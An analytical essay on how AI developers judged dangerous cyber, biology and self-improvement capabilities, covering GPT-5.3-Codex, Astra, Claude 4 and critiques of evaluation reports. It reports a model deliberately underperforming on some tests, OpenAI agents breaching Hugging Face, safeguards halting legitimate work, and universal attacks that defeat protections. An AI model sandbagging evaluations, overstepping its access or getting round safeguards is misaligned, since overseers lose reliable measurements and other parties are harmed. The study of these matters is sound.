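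GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A model at this level removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company considers passing the "canary thresholds" on three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one test, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could not rule out High.

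| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking challenges | Finding and exploiting flaws | About the same as its successor | About the same as its predecessor |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency in attacking web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Complete operations in a simulated network | 53% | 80% |

OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the operational consistency required for High, and it tests consistency with CVE-Bench. The company ran 34 problems three times each, for 102 attempts, so the difference between the two models' scores, 87% and 90%, is about three attempts and could easily be due to chance. If the decision depended on this test, the models' different classifications were partly due to chance. The Cyber Range results are better evidence of a real change, since GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed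 eight. OpenAI also considered other evidence in each decision.

Requiring a model to pass every test before treating it as High makes the capability easier to rule out. If each of three tests has a 5% chance of failing a model that really is High, and these errors are independent, such a model would fail at least one test about 14% of the time. A developer can justify the rule if it knows that each test rarely fails a capable model.

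The security company Irregular, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found less cause for concern. The model solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. It averaged 86% in simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 100% for the general-purpose GPT-5.2. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls High a "conservative deployment posture". But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model "hits" High. That would mean the capability is present, which OpenAI doesn't claim in the system card.

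After release, OpenAI used monitors to send suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, which it considered less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company expected these measures to affect a very small portion of traffic. People who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity to keep using them.

For AI self-improvement, by contrast, OpenAI says in the system card that it "can rule out High", the level at which a model performs like a good mid-career research engineer. OpenAI relied on two tests, one of reproducing changes to its own software and one of diagnosing 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. The model did about as well as its predecessors on the first test and slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex on the second. However, Apollo Research found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects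 such as biology and chemistry. Apollo did not report this for engineering tasks, but the finding is a reason to put less weight on a low score.

### Astra

OpenAI's next announcement concerned Critical, the level above High. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, the company said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It cited a few days of internal evaluations and expert judgement. In a news article reposted by the office of US Representative Ted Lieu, OpenAI called these evaluations preliminary and said it was still assessing the model.

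This time OpenAI needed safeguards during development as well as at release, because the Critical level requires both. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, and would slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place.

OpenAI's wording became firmer as more evidence came in. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) said, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". OpenAI meant that, with suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without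 a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

The doubt lasted 25 days. If OpenAI had waited for a positive finding before restricting its internal work, it would have handled a Critical model under weaker rules during that time.

OpenAI planned to release a version of Astra widely but limit access to its most powerful cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards could mistake legitimate work for misuse, even work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user might then have to review the flagged action, while a task run through software connected directly to the model would stop. These interruptions are part of the loss from needless safeguards, and they could be substantial for a customer whose task has been running for hours.

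### Evidence, severity and the cost of safeguards

In spring 2025, Google accelerated its work on safeguards but did not treat Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview as having reached the critical level for cyberattacks. The model had passed the early-warning threshold, according to a Google statement quoted in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), and Google thought a revision within months might reach the critical level. Newman and colleagues welcome the disclosure but find it "chilling" that Google alone decided where the threshold was and whether the model had crossed it.

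| Model and hazard | Conclusion | Main reason | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, weapons help for novices | Could not rule out | Uplift close to the limit | Applied ASL-3 |
| Sonnet 4, weapons help for novices | Below the threshold | Weaker results than Opus 4 | Kept ordinary safeguards |
| Opus 4, help for state programmes | Far below the threshold | Results like an earlier model's | Did not apply ASL-4 |
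| ChatGPT agent, biology | No definitive evidence | Small gains adding up | Applied High safeguards |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, cyber | Below High | Not consistent enough | Did not apply High safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber | Could not rule out High | Passed all three tests | Applied High safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, self-improvement | Ruled out High | No better than its predecessors | Did not apply High safeguards |
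| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, cyber | Past the alert, below the critical level | Strong test performance | Accelerated work on safeguards |
| Astra, cyber | Could not rule out Critical, then judged it met | Internal tests and experts | Slowed development, limited access |

Evidence clearly had some effect on these decisions. Anthropic assessed Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 at the same time for the same hazard, with the same safeguards available, and gave stronger protection to Opus 4, which had the more worrying results. Evidence explains less of OpenAI's decision to treat ChatGPT agent as High, because on many tests it performed much like o3, which OpenAI had released without treating it as High.

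The severity of the hazard does not explain the pattern well. A more severe hazard calls for stronger evidence, yet Anthropic used methods it called preliminary to dismiss the possibility that its model could substantially help state weapons programmes.

Release could still be reasonable if the capability was very improbable to begin with. If a developer starts with a credence of 0.5% that a model has the capability and the loss ratio is 1,000, the tests need to divide the odds by only about five, compared with 111 for a developer that starts at 10%. With a loss ratio of 10,000, the first developer's tests need to divide the odds by about 50. Most of the argument for ruling out the more severe hazard then rests on the starting credence, so the developer most needs to defend that figure.

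In the releases of 2025 and early 2026, the safeguards were ready and fairly cheap. Anthropic had prepared its ASL-3 safeguards in advance, and OpenAI had spent more than a year on its biological safeguards. Cheap safeguards raise the loss ratio and therefore the acceptance threshold, so a developer that has them should be quicker to say that it cannot rule out a capability. But a developer might also avoid saying so because its safeguards are expensive or unfinished, even when the evidence is just as worrying. The releases up to February 2026 are not evidence for one motive over the other, because either would make a developer cautious when safeguards are cheap.

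Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI expressed doubt before its safeguards were ready and accepted a delay. This suggests that developers sometimes say "cannot rule out" even when it delays a release. But it is only one case, and it came soon after OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI named both the breach and Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. Under that much scrutiny, it may have been more cautious than usual.

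The Sonnet 4 decision is the hardest to reconcile with a high loss ratio. Anthropic already had the classifiers, so extending them to a second model would mainly have added running costs and false alarms. If both were small compared with the harm, Anthropic needed to be very confident that Sonnet 4 lacked the capability, and two scores in the middle zone don't obviously justify that confidence. Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results as sensitive, and the withheld results may have given it stronger reasons. It says it shared its full assessment with outside partners.

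### What the evaluation reports left unexplained

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in 2025 that developers' evaluation reports mostly did not support their claims of safety. He mainly objected that developers published strong scores without explaining why those scores indicated that a model was safe. For example, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats, but did not say what result would have led it to conclude that they could. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests the company reported.

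He also called some of Anthropic's limits absurd, including those for the uplift trial. The trial's results support him. The control group averaged 25%, so a fivefold uplift, the level at which Anthropic expected significant additional risk, would have required an average of 125%. No model, however dangerous, could have reached it. The lower limit of 2.8 times could be exceeded, with an average score above 70%.

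Stein-Perlman suspected that developers were also getting weaker performance from their models than others could. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 on part of a test of AI research skills, although METR had obtained 0.51 from the previous version. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. In another case, Google DeepMind raised a model's score from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one.

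Ho and Berg, of the research organisation Epoch AI, similarly asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion about Opus 4. Anthropic had conceded in its own report that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts. Under the standard, developers should report which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, how they elicited the model's performance, and how people did on the same test. The standard covers the quality of reporting, so a report could meet every criterion and still describe a poor test.

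In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they considered, and at least one fully met eight. But no test came close to meeting all the criteria that applied to it. The best-reported test for Claude 4 at least partly met 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini met 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing. They did not assess uplift trials or red teaming, which fall outside the standard, so the results don't cover all the evidence behind Anthropic's decision.

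Missing details could change how a reader understood the results. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models and showed that it had improved. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI used an easier, multiple-choice form of SecureBio's virology test, which showed no improvement from o1 to its successor o3 because both scored 59%. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

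None of the three reports stated what combination of results would have changed the developer's conclusion, although Anthropic gave a limit for many individual tests and OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may prefer to judge the evidence as a whole, and ask only for an indicative statement beforehand, which a developer could later revise. For Sonnet 4, Anthropic might have said that it would apply ASL-3 if the model scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks. It would then have had to apply the safeguards or explain why it had changed its mind.

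Stein-Perlman noted that by autumn 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and relied on safeguards rather than on the absence of those capabilities. He thought some companies' protections against misuse through their own services seemed adequate if they were always on, and he praised the detail that Anthropic and OpenAI had published. He was much less convinced that the companies could stop criminals from stealing the models' weights, and found xAI's claim that it could do so very implausible.

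A developer that relies on safeguards still has to rule out the possibility that someone can get round them. For ChatGPT agent, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, methods that reliably defeat the protections, and OpenAI fixed them all before release. OpenAI acknowledged that people might find others, but judged the risk "sufficiently minimized" because such attacks are hard to discover, because it bans users who try, and because it expected to learn of published attacks quickly. As with capability tests, failing to find an eighth attack would not prove that none exists.
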